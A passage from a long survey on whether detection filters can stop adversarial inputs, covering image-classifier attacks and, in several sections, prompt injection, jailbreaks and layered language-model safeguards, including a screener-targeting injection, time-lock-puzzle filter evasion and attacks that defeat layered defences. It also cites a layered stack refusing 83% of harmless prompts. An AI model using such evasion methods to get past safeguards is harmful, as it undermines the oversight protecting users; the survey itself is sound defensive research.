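Here E is the average over natural data, and ρ and γ are positive numbers. The shape of an ear might be a robust feature. A faint texture that occurs more often in photographs of gibbons could predict the label just as well, but a small change to the image could reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training uses any feature that helps predict the label, including fragile ones.

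To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class at random for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong. The researchers then trained a network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered ones. On CIFAR-10 it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

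A small part of that accuracy might have come from visible features that the alterations had slightly strengthened. A second version of the experiment rules this out. Ilyas and colleagues chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled as a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would consistently learn the wrong classes and do badly on ordinary images. The network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet, so the faint alterations must have contained patterns that help identify real photographs.

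On the same account, attacks transfer between models because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images. Attacks built against the original classifier transferred most often to the kinds that had learned most from those images.

On this view, an altered panda contains patterns that really do indicate a gibbon in natural photographs. A filter trained on those photographs may treat the patterns as normal, and filtering leaves the classifier just as dependent on them. But the combination of gibbon texture and panda shape may still be abnormal, since a real gibbon has both the texture and the shape of a gibbon. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones in natural data. If so, a filter could in principle detect images in which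 the two indicate different classes.

Fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial inputs. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial inputs that do not use these features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. A second model may not share these blind spots, but it will not necessarily reject the inputs that exploit them.

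### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Sceptics assume that the attacker knows how the filter works. This assumption comes from a rule, published by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and argue that designers cannot reasonably expect to keep a defence algorithm secret.

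"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" allows a defence to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can qualify. A fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A filter's trained weights are a poor secret by this standard, because replacing them means training again and an attacker can often succeed without them by training a substitute.

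*The Taboo Trap* (2018) proposes a filter with a key. The filter checks a function of some of the classifier's activations, and the key is the choice of function and activations, either of which the defender can change. A vendor could then give its mass-market and industrial versions different keys so that attacks developed on the first would not work on the second, but this fails if attacks transfer between keys.

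*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding the design of a well-built system can make attacks harder, and objects only to relying on secrecy. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* says that a convincing test should assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the system. Carlini and Wagner tested against an attacker unaware of the filter only to show that some filters failed even then. They later regretted not making this explicit, and discouraged others from citing their work to justify such a weak test.

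### Why a filter may fail but need not

The four steps show only that a filter may fail. Answers that nobody has checked can still be right, and a search might find no inputs that fool both models, either because none exist or because they take too much effort to find.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) prove in *Beyond Perturbations* that a system can keep such errors rare even when the attacker may submit any inputs. Their classifier may abstain, and it receives the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers. If the true rule belongs to a class of limited complexity (bounded VC dimension), the classifier gives few wrong answers on the batch and rejects few natural inputs, even against an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power.

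Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), argues that learning with arbitrary test inputs requires both the option to abstain and access to those inputs in advance. A filter that judges each image as it arrives does not have that advance access. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which extends the approach, notes that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, although they may abstain on altered inputs instead of mislabelling them.

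Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) prove in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that fooling inputs can exist but be computationally infeasible to find. They start with a vulnerable classifier and attach a digital signature to every natural input. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. The filter rejects any input whose signature does not match. An attacker who alters the input needs a new signature for it. With unlimited time, the attacker could find one by trying every string, but with realistic resources they would have to break the signature scheme.

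In the full construction, each input contains its own public key, encoded with an error-correcting code so that an attacker cannot replace it with their own key by making a small change.

This disproves the claim that every filter must fail, but it relies on an untrained filter. A signature shows that an input hasn't changed since someone signed it, not that it looks natural, and most photographs are unsigned. Garg and colleagues left open whether computational difficulty could protect practical tasks such as image classification. The difficulty would also have to be large, since *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* does not count a defence as more robust if it only slows an attack from one second to ten.

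### A filter for the filter

If an attacker can fool the filter, the designer might add a second filter to check what the first one accepts. The same argument applies however many filters the designer adds, because the filters and the classifier together are still one function learned from finite data.

An adaptive attacker searches directly for inputs that every filter accepts, so the filters' misses can't be treated as independent. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks therefore can't be assumed to miss only 0.1% together. In the linear example, each new filter removes only one direction out of 10,000. Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget of 1, the size of the change that raised every pixel by 0.01, and the defender adds 100 filters with unrelated random weights. The attacker could leave all 100 filter scores unchanged and still move the classifier's score by about 99.5, compared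 with 100 without the filters.

Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, makes the same objection about prompt injection, in which outside text overrides an operator's instructions to a language model. If a second language model screens that text, the text can contain instructions for the screener too. Willison quotes an attack by Marco Bueno that tells the screener to report that no injection took place. He argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is inadequate because attackers will find the remaining 1%.

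Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, observe that someone must make sure a filter is safe if it is as powerful as the language model it guards. For weaker filters, they prove that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. The attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a long computation to solve. The language model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and a specially constructed model, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived, so it does not show that models in use have this weakness.

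In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue more broadly that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will evade them, but the proof does not establish this. The statement Vassilev treats as unprovable concerns the length of the programs that could output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The claim also fails for a filter that rejects every prompt. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof does not show attackers how to find an evasive prompt, so defenders can still make attacks harder by adding rules.

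The regress would stop at a layer whose protection does not depend on a learned model being right. Willison's example is the defence against SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent it by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as code. *100 percent* points out that a programmer who applies this fix wrongly can correct the mistake and regain full protection. The signature check is similar, but neither method can be used to judge whether an unsigned photograph looks natural.

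A learned filter could also end the regress if a proof covered every input the attacker might submit, or if rejecting bad inputs were easy enough to learn without exploitable errors. A later section examines whether rejection is easier than classification. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about both routes. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, they write that robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that nobody can formally analyse the security that external detectors give language models.

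## The case for imperfect filters as one layer of protection

A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. It can stop casual attackers and slow down the rest, and each rejected input alerts the operator to a possible attack.

AI developers and government security bodies have stated this view. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and that it aims to keep making attacks harder. Anthropic introduced a new set of filters in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) while acknowledging that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers can at best make such attacks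 less likely or less damaging, and he advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### Raising the cost of an attack

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes measuring safeguards by how much time they add to an attacker's work. Testers try to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards, and the developer records how many requests they complete and how many hours they spend. The developer then combines these figures with estimates of how long a harmful project takes and how much time a would-be attacker will spend on it.

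Suppose an attacker's project takes ten weeks without the model and four with its help. If getting past the safeguards takes another eight weeks, the attacker would finish sooner without the model. The safeguards have then removed the model's advantage, even though anyone who spends the eight weeks gets past them. Clymer and colleagues apply the method only to novices with less than $30,000, not to well-funded groups.

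The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evidence that safeguards can make attacks harder. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), its testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, a universal jailbreak took about 40 times more expert effort on one model than on another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Seven hours would put off a curious user but probably not someone planning a serious crime. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards together, so they don't show how much the filters contributed.

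A filter's alarms also let the operator respond. In the system Clymer and colleagues describe, the filters log every request they reject. An account that keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. Human reviewers examine the worst cases and can report them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can reveal the attack before it works.

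Banning accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter can add protection. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing the filter, regardless of earlier attempts, an attacker with unlimited attempts needs 20 on average. If the operator closes an account at its third alarm, the chance of success on each account is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, so the attacker needs about seven accounts on average. A real attacker may learn from each failure and need fewer.

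Such a rule depends on a low false alarm rate. At 1%, an ordinary user who sends 1,000 inputs would set off ten alarms on average and almost certainly lose the account. At 0.01%, only about one such user in 6,500 would reach three alarms, if false alarms occurred at random. They probably don't, because some users, such as chemistry teachers, ask questions that look more suspicious than most people's.

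In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), AISI defeated two developers' filters using accounts exempt from bans. It noted that repeated alarms would probably have led to bans on standard accounts, and recommended using several layers of defence and monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

### When miss rates multiply

The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, together they should miss 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that this calculation requires the layers to fail independently.

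Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that examine the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both miss rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ. Independent filters (ρ = 0) together miss 1% of attacks. A correlation of 0.5 raises this to 5.5%, and at ρ = 1 the filters miss exactly the same attacks, so the second one adds nothing.

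An adaptive attacker searches for inputs that both filters accept, so the filters' misses coincide and the pair catches none of the inputs the search finds.

Without such an attacker, multiplying the filters' miss rates sometimes gives a good estimate of their combined miss rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as running commands or deleting files. The test included 560 actions that the filters should block. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent filters. But two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected from independent filters. By the formula above, the correlation between their misses was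 about 0.43.

Yang also found that a filter's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to a group of judges. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions when used alone, but for each group of three judges it caught two or three actions that the group had missed, counting referral to a human as a miss. Yang warns that these results do not carry over to adaptive attackers, since anyone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

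Alotaibi and Ahmed ran adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older and weakly protected language model, using an evolutionary search to write prompts for 100 harmful requests. One safeguard, a guard model, stopped nearly all of these prompts, so they also tested the other six without it. When they attacked the six separately, 47% of requests got past every one. When they attacked the six together, 57% got through. The best of the six let through 65% by itself, so layering helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests suggested. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

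*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that use or plan layered defences. In its tests, a pipeline stopped every attempt by the strongest fixed attack but let through 71% of attempts by an attack that targeted each layer in turn.

### Combining weak image defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of weak defences to see whether they could together make a strong one.

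- Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the three answers differ too much.
- An ensemble of specialists combines a general classifier with others that each cover only some of the classes, and treats disagreement as a sign of attack.
- The third combination joins the filters of Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues, and rejects an image if any of the three flags it.

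Warren He and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every detail of each defence. They drew 100 test images from each data set, dropped those the classifier already got wrong, and searched for the smallest change to each remaining image that would defeat the whole combination. To attack the three filters, they took the highest suspicion score as D(x) and used it in Carlini and Wagner's combined classifier. An image with D(x) below zero passed all three filters.

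The attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average L2 size of the change they needed.

| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Ensemble of specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three filters | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

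On MNIST, fooling feature squeezing required a change 23% larger than fooling its strongest part alone. Compared with no defence, the specialists raised the required change by 81% and the three filters raised it by about 60%. Even so, a change of 0.18 is only about a tenth the size of the faint 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 picture described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the squeezing combination required a smaller change than the single part did, probably because the search against the single part had not found the smallest change that works.

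The three filters also missed many of the same images when the attacker targeted only one of them. Images built to beat Gong and colleagues' filter also beat Feinman's filter 96% of the time and Metzen's 43%. Images built to beat Feinman's filter beat the other two less often, 21% and 18% of the time.

The experiment by He and colleagues is strong evidence that combining these filters does not stop a fully informed attacker. But they measured how much an image had to change, not how much time or money the attack took, so the experiment is weaker evidence about attackers who don't know the filters' parameters or who risk losing an account with each attempt.

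### Rare attacks and false alarms

Alarms are most useful to an operator when a fair share of them are real, which is hard to achieve when attacks are rare. If a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks, a filter that catches 95% of attacks raises 95 true alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

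In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πc / ( πc + (1 − π)f )

| Catch rate | False alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

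Catching every attack barely changes the share of alarms that are real, but lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% raises it to about half. At five minutes per alarm, the lower rate also cuts review time from about 840 hours to 16.

Tests of real filters show the same effect. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests prompt-injection filters, 89% of one filter's alarms would be real if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that a filter with a respectable AUC of 88% raised 12 false alarms for each true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The share of real alarms also depended on the harmless cases, and was about 12% when they were ordinary but only 4% when they were deliberately difficult.

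An operator can improve these odds by checking fewer inputs. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests concentrating on high-value decisions, where attacks may make up a larger share of the traffic. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what each one triggers. A bank can justify more of them if each leads to a phone call before a large transfer than if each blocks a routine call.

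Adding layers can raise or lower the false alarm rate, depending on how the system combines them. For example, if two independent filters each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of ordinary inputs, a system that rejects whatever either filter flags will miss 1% of attacks but reject about 2% of ordinary inputs. A system that rejects only what both flag will reject 0.01% of ordinary inputs but miss 19% of attacks.

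Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack rejected a prompt if any layer flagged it. It refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. Anthropic instead screens every exchange with a first filter that takes little compute and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate filter. The first filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, and the whole system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of live use. However, an attack the first filter misses never reaches the second.

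### When an imperfect filter is enough

An imperfect filter is most useful when the harm from each miss is limited. If each of the 100 attacks in the example would cost the service $1,000, a filter that catches 95 of them saves $95,000, minus the cost of false alarms. At $10 each, false alarms would cost about $100,000 at a rate of 1%, which is more than the filter saves, but only about $1,000 at a rate of 0.01%.

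The same filter is nearly useless if a single successful attack would be catastrophic. If 100 independent attacks each have a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. With a miss rate of one in a thousand, the chance is still 9.5%. Keeping it to 1% would require a miss rate of about 0.01%, which would be even harder to achieve against attackers who learn from failure.

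The case for imperfect filters also depends on retries being risky or difficult for the attacker. An attacker who has a copy of the filter, or can train a close enough substitute, can test millions of inputs in private without setting off an alarm or risking an account. Willison's objection, that attackers will find the 1% of attacks a filter misses, is strongest in these cases.

Once an attack is shared, others can use it with little effort, even if it was hard to find. If an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, that is about 25 seconds of work per user. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to pay for reports of jailbreaks, buy jailbreaks on black markets when novices could afford them, and retrain the model and its filters every 24 hours. These measures limit the damage only if the developer discovers a shared attack soon after it starts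 to spread.

David C recommends limiting what a successful attack can do. For example, a language model that reads email from strangers should only have access to tools that those strangers could use themselves. David C concludes that if the remaining risk is intolerable, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

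## Are adversarial inputs unrealistic?

A realism filter can catch an attack only if the attack makes the input unlike natural data. The 2017 filters relied on the assumption that attacks do this by pushing an image off the manifold, the thin region that natural images fill. In the weak version of this claim, attacks usually leave the manifold because nothing makes them stay. In the strong version, they have to leave it to fool the classifier. If the weak version is true, a filter can stop fixed attacks, but it can stop adaptive ones only if the strong version is also true.

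In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the claim on pictures whose manifold they knew exactly. They randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Each picture has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. But for a given letter and font, six numbers for the shift, shear, scale and rotation determine every pixel. The pictures of one letter in one font therefore lie on a six-dimensional surface, while nearly all other points in the space look like static.

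The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each attacked picture, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest point on the surface. That point was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved the picture off the surface at nearly a right angle. They got a similar result for handwritten characters, although they could only approximate that surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

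This is good evidence for the weak version, but a random change would also be nearly at a right angle to the surface. If the surface is nearly flat over short distances, only about 6/784 of a random change's squared length lies along it, so the change moves the picture off the surface by 99.6% of its own length. A filter that measures distance from the surface would therefore treat a slightly noisy picture much like an attacked one. PixelDefend's probability score had the same problem.

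### Blank borders and density scores

Carlini and Wagner examined two supposed signs of attack and found that neither was reliable. One came from a filter by Hendrycks and Gimpel that uses principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from those in which the training images vary most to those in which they hardly vary. The last patterns contributed far more to attacked MNIST digits than to natural ones, as one would expect if attacks moved images off the manifold.

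The difference came from how MNIST's makers had prepared the pictures. They centred each digit on a slightly larger grid, so the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 patterns consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack program makes small changes everywhere, including the border, and so produces values that natural digits almost never have. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and attacked images.

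The attacked digits had left the manifold, but adversarial digits don't have to. Carlini and Wagner also built some by changing only the leading patterns, so the filter had detected a side effect of how the attack program worked.

The other sign was a low score on Feinman and colleagues' density filter. For each CIFAR-10 test image, Carlini and Wagner found the closest adversarial version they could and scored both. In 80% of cases the adversarial version had a higher density than the original, even though the attack ignored the filter. Feinman and colleagues had found that a different attack nearly always lowered the density, so the result depends heavily on the attack.

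The filter measures density in the classifier's last hidden layer, and an attack works by changing the activations in that layer. If an attack gives an altered image of a truck the activations of a typical frog, the filter will score it as a typical frog. The 80% figure therefore does not mean that the altered pixels looked more natural, and a model of the pixels might still flag them as unusual. On MNIST, the density filter did detect attacks that were not designed to evade it.

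### Errors among perfectly natural inputs

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural photographs, so researchers have studied artificial data whose manifold is known exactly. The two-sphere experiment described earlier comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). In the experiment's 500-dimensional space, an input is realistic if and only if its distance from the centre is exactly 1 or 1.3.

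Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its own sphere. The attack still found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

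A simpler network shows how errors can escape such a large test. It answers "outer sphere" when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are learned numbers. The network is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 α's lay outside this range. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum is close to the average α. If that average is about 0.8, the answer is right, because the high and low values cancel. But suppose α₁ is 1.2. A point with z₁ = 1 and all other coordinates zero also lies on the inner sphere, and its sum is 1.2, so the network puts it on the outer one. Random sampling would practically never produce this point, but an attacker can move towards it.

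Gilmer and colleagues also proved that small error rates force errors to be close to most points on the inner sphere. If a model gets a share p of that sphere right, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a bell curve needs to include a share p. With 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance, to 0.21.

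The proof relies on the fact that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator. A model's errors are as far as possible from all other points when they form a round cap around one pole. On an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, a cap with 1% of the surface ends about 11 degrees from the pole, far from most points. On a 500-dimensional sphere, a cap with 1% of the surface has to extend about 84 degrees from the pole, so most points are just outside its edge.

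In this setting, the strong version of the manifold claim is false. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs show no sign of tampering, because they are ordinary errors that happen to be close to correctly classified points.

The result may not carry over to photographs. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits and was on average 6.59 away from a digit. The errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of MNIST doesn't force errors to be that close. Errors are also avoidable on the spheres, where the simpler network learned a perfect boundary when given unlimited training data.

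*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also gives a method that classifies the spheres robustly. The method links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2 (about 1.41). Two random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly √2 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and one from each sphere are about 1.64 apart. The inner points therefore form one large linked group while the outer points stay isolated, and a small change to a point does not alter this. So the spheres show that realistic adversarial inputs can exist, but not that every classifier must have them.

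### Models that prefer the wrong pictures

Even if attacks did leave the manifold, a filter would need a reliable way to detect this. PixelDefend uses the probability that a generative model assigns to an image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether such models give low probability to unfamiliar images. They trained a generative model, Glow, on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, then measured the probability it assigned to the house numbers in SVHN.

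The usual score is bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. Unseen CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 values in each picture, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and each bit doubles the probability density. The model therefore assigned a far higher density to house numbers than to the kind of picture it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and when they trained it on faces and tested it on house numbers. They also found it with two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which PixelDefend uses. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 pictures.

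PixelDefend rejects only images it scores as improbable, so if it screened inputs for an animal classifier, it would probably score a photo of a house number as more normal than most animal photos and accept it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They argue that the most probable inputs need not be typical. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but a real sequence will have about 600, because there are vastly more sequences of that kind. The typical set consists of the sequences that make up nearly all the probability, and here it excludes the single most probable sequence.

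Images can behave the same way. Take a model that starts with a plain grey picture and adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to each of d values. The plain grey picture has the highest density, but nearly all of the model's samples lie about σ√d away from it. For a CIFAR-10-sized picture this is about 55σ, so the samples never look plain grey. In the clothing experiment, an all-black image had the highest density of anything tested, yet the model never generated one.

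On this view, a filter should reject inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. For a batch of M inputs, the proposed test accepts the batch if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

where p(xₘ) is the model's density for input m, H is the average of −log p over the training data, and ε is a tolerance set from held-out natural images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged every batch of ten house numbers. It flagged 42% of batches of two, which is a more relevant figure for a filter that has to judge inputs one at a time.

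A larger batch does not fix all of the test's failures. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on faces, CIFAR-10 pictures had almost the same spread of densities as faces, and their average was closer to H than that of unseen faces. So no tolerance could reject the CIFAR-10 pictures and accept the faces. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) raises the more basic difficulty that the typical set is hard to define for anything but simple distributions.

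These experiments used ordinary images from a different data set, not attacks, and PixelCNN did assign lower probabilities to attacked images in PixelDefend's tests. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether pixel models assign low probabilities to attacks. They are stronger evidence that a high probability does not make an input realistic, so an attacker can look for inputs that get a high probability and still fool the classifier.

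### Attacks that start from realistic images

An attacker can also limit the search to realistic images. The usual method relies on a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The attacker changes the code instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce.

Stutz and colleagues used a separate generator for each class. They encoded a natural image, changed each number in its code by at most 0.3 to increase the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. The changes altered visible features. For example, one removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and another the collar of a pullover. The researchers found such errors in every data set they tried, but the errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial inputs.

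When Stutz and colleagues used more training images, the success rate of attacks on the manifold fell along with the ordinary test error, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. A filter that confined attackers to the manifold might therefore still be useful, because the remaining errors would be harder to find and more training data would reduce them. The experiment's weak point is its generators, because most of the images they produced for photographs of faces were not very realistic.

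Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the natural starting image altogether. Three of the four had also designed PixelDefend. They trained a generator g that takes a code z and an intended class y, then searched for a code whose picture x = g(z, y) minimised

−log f(t | x) − λ · log c(y | x)

plus a penalty that kept z close to a random starting code. Here f(t | x) is the target classifier's confidence in a wrong class t, c(y | x) is a second classifier's confidence in the intended class, and λ balances the two. As with pixels, small changes to many numbers in the code can add up to a large change in the classifier's score.

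Song and colleagues had no original images to compare their pictures against, so they asked five people to label each one. An attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class and the classifier did not. The attack succeeded 84% to 91% of the time against three classifiers that had been trained on adversarial inputs to resist attack, one each for digits, house numbers and faces.

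Song and colleagues also attacked two digit classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that, for most images, no change below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. The proofs don't cover new images made from scratch. To measure realism, the researchers showed people an adversarial picture beside a natural one and asked them to pick out the artificial one. If the two were indistinguishable, people would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, the researchers ran an ordinary pixel attack that allowed changes large enough for it to succeed about as often as their own.

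| Classifier | Attack | Success rate | How often people spotted the artificial picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First certified defence | Generated from scratch | 86.6% | 76.8% |
| First certified defence | Large pixel changes | 86.0% | 92.9% |
| Second certified defence | Generated from scratch | 88.8% | 78.2% |
| Second certified defence | Large pixel changes | 83.5% | 87.6% |

The generated digits were more realistic than the heavily altered ones, but people still spotted them more than three times in four. The comparison does not show whether the attack or the generator made them look unrealistic. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) helps to separate the two effects. It used StyleGAN, a better generator, to make pictures of scenes and objects. People judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's ordinary output realistic, compared with 74.3% and 70.8% for two kinds of adversarial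 output. By majority vote, they also labelled 99.2% of the adversarial pictures correctly. The attack therefore reduced realism only slightly, and most of the shortfall came from the generator.

Generators have improved since then. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over 1,000 steps until a picture appears. After each step, the attack nudges the unfinished picture x towards the attacker's chosen wrong class t:

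x ← x + σ² · s · ∇ log f(t | x)

Here σ² is the amount of randomness at that step, s sets the strength of the nudge, and f is the target classifier's confidence. The next denoising step tends to smooth away whatever looks unnatural. The attack can also copy the important parts of a reference photograph into the picture.

Against ResNet-50, a standard image network, ScoreAdv succeeded 97.6% of the time when it could use that network's gradients. The same pictures fooled nine other networks 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary many-step pixel attack. Huang and Tang measured realism with computed scores. FID compares the statistics of a set of pictures with those of natural pictures, and LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person. Lower is better for both, and ScoreAdv scored 44.9 and 0.124, while the pixel attack scored 72.7 and 0.276.

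A purification test supports the same conclusion. On another network, Inception-v3, a diffusion-based purifier called DiffPure cut the pixel attack's success rate from 94.2% to 43.0%, but ScoreAdv's only from 93.4% to 74.7%. If the errors ScoreAdv causes depended on unnatural details, removing those details should have prevented more of them.

However, computed scores are a poor substitute for human judgement, and a picture can score better than a pixel attack and still be distinguishable from a photograph. A filter trained to recognise generated pictures might reject many of these attacks, but it would do so by detecting that they were generated, so it would also reject harmless generated pictures.

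### A case where evasion weakened the attack

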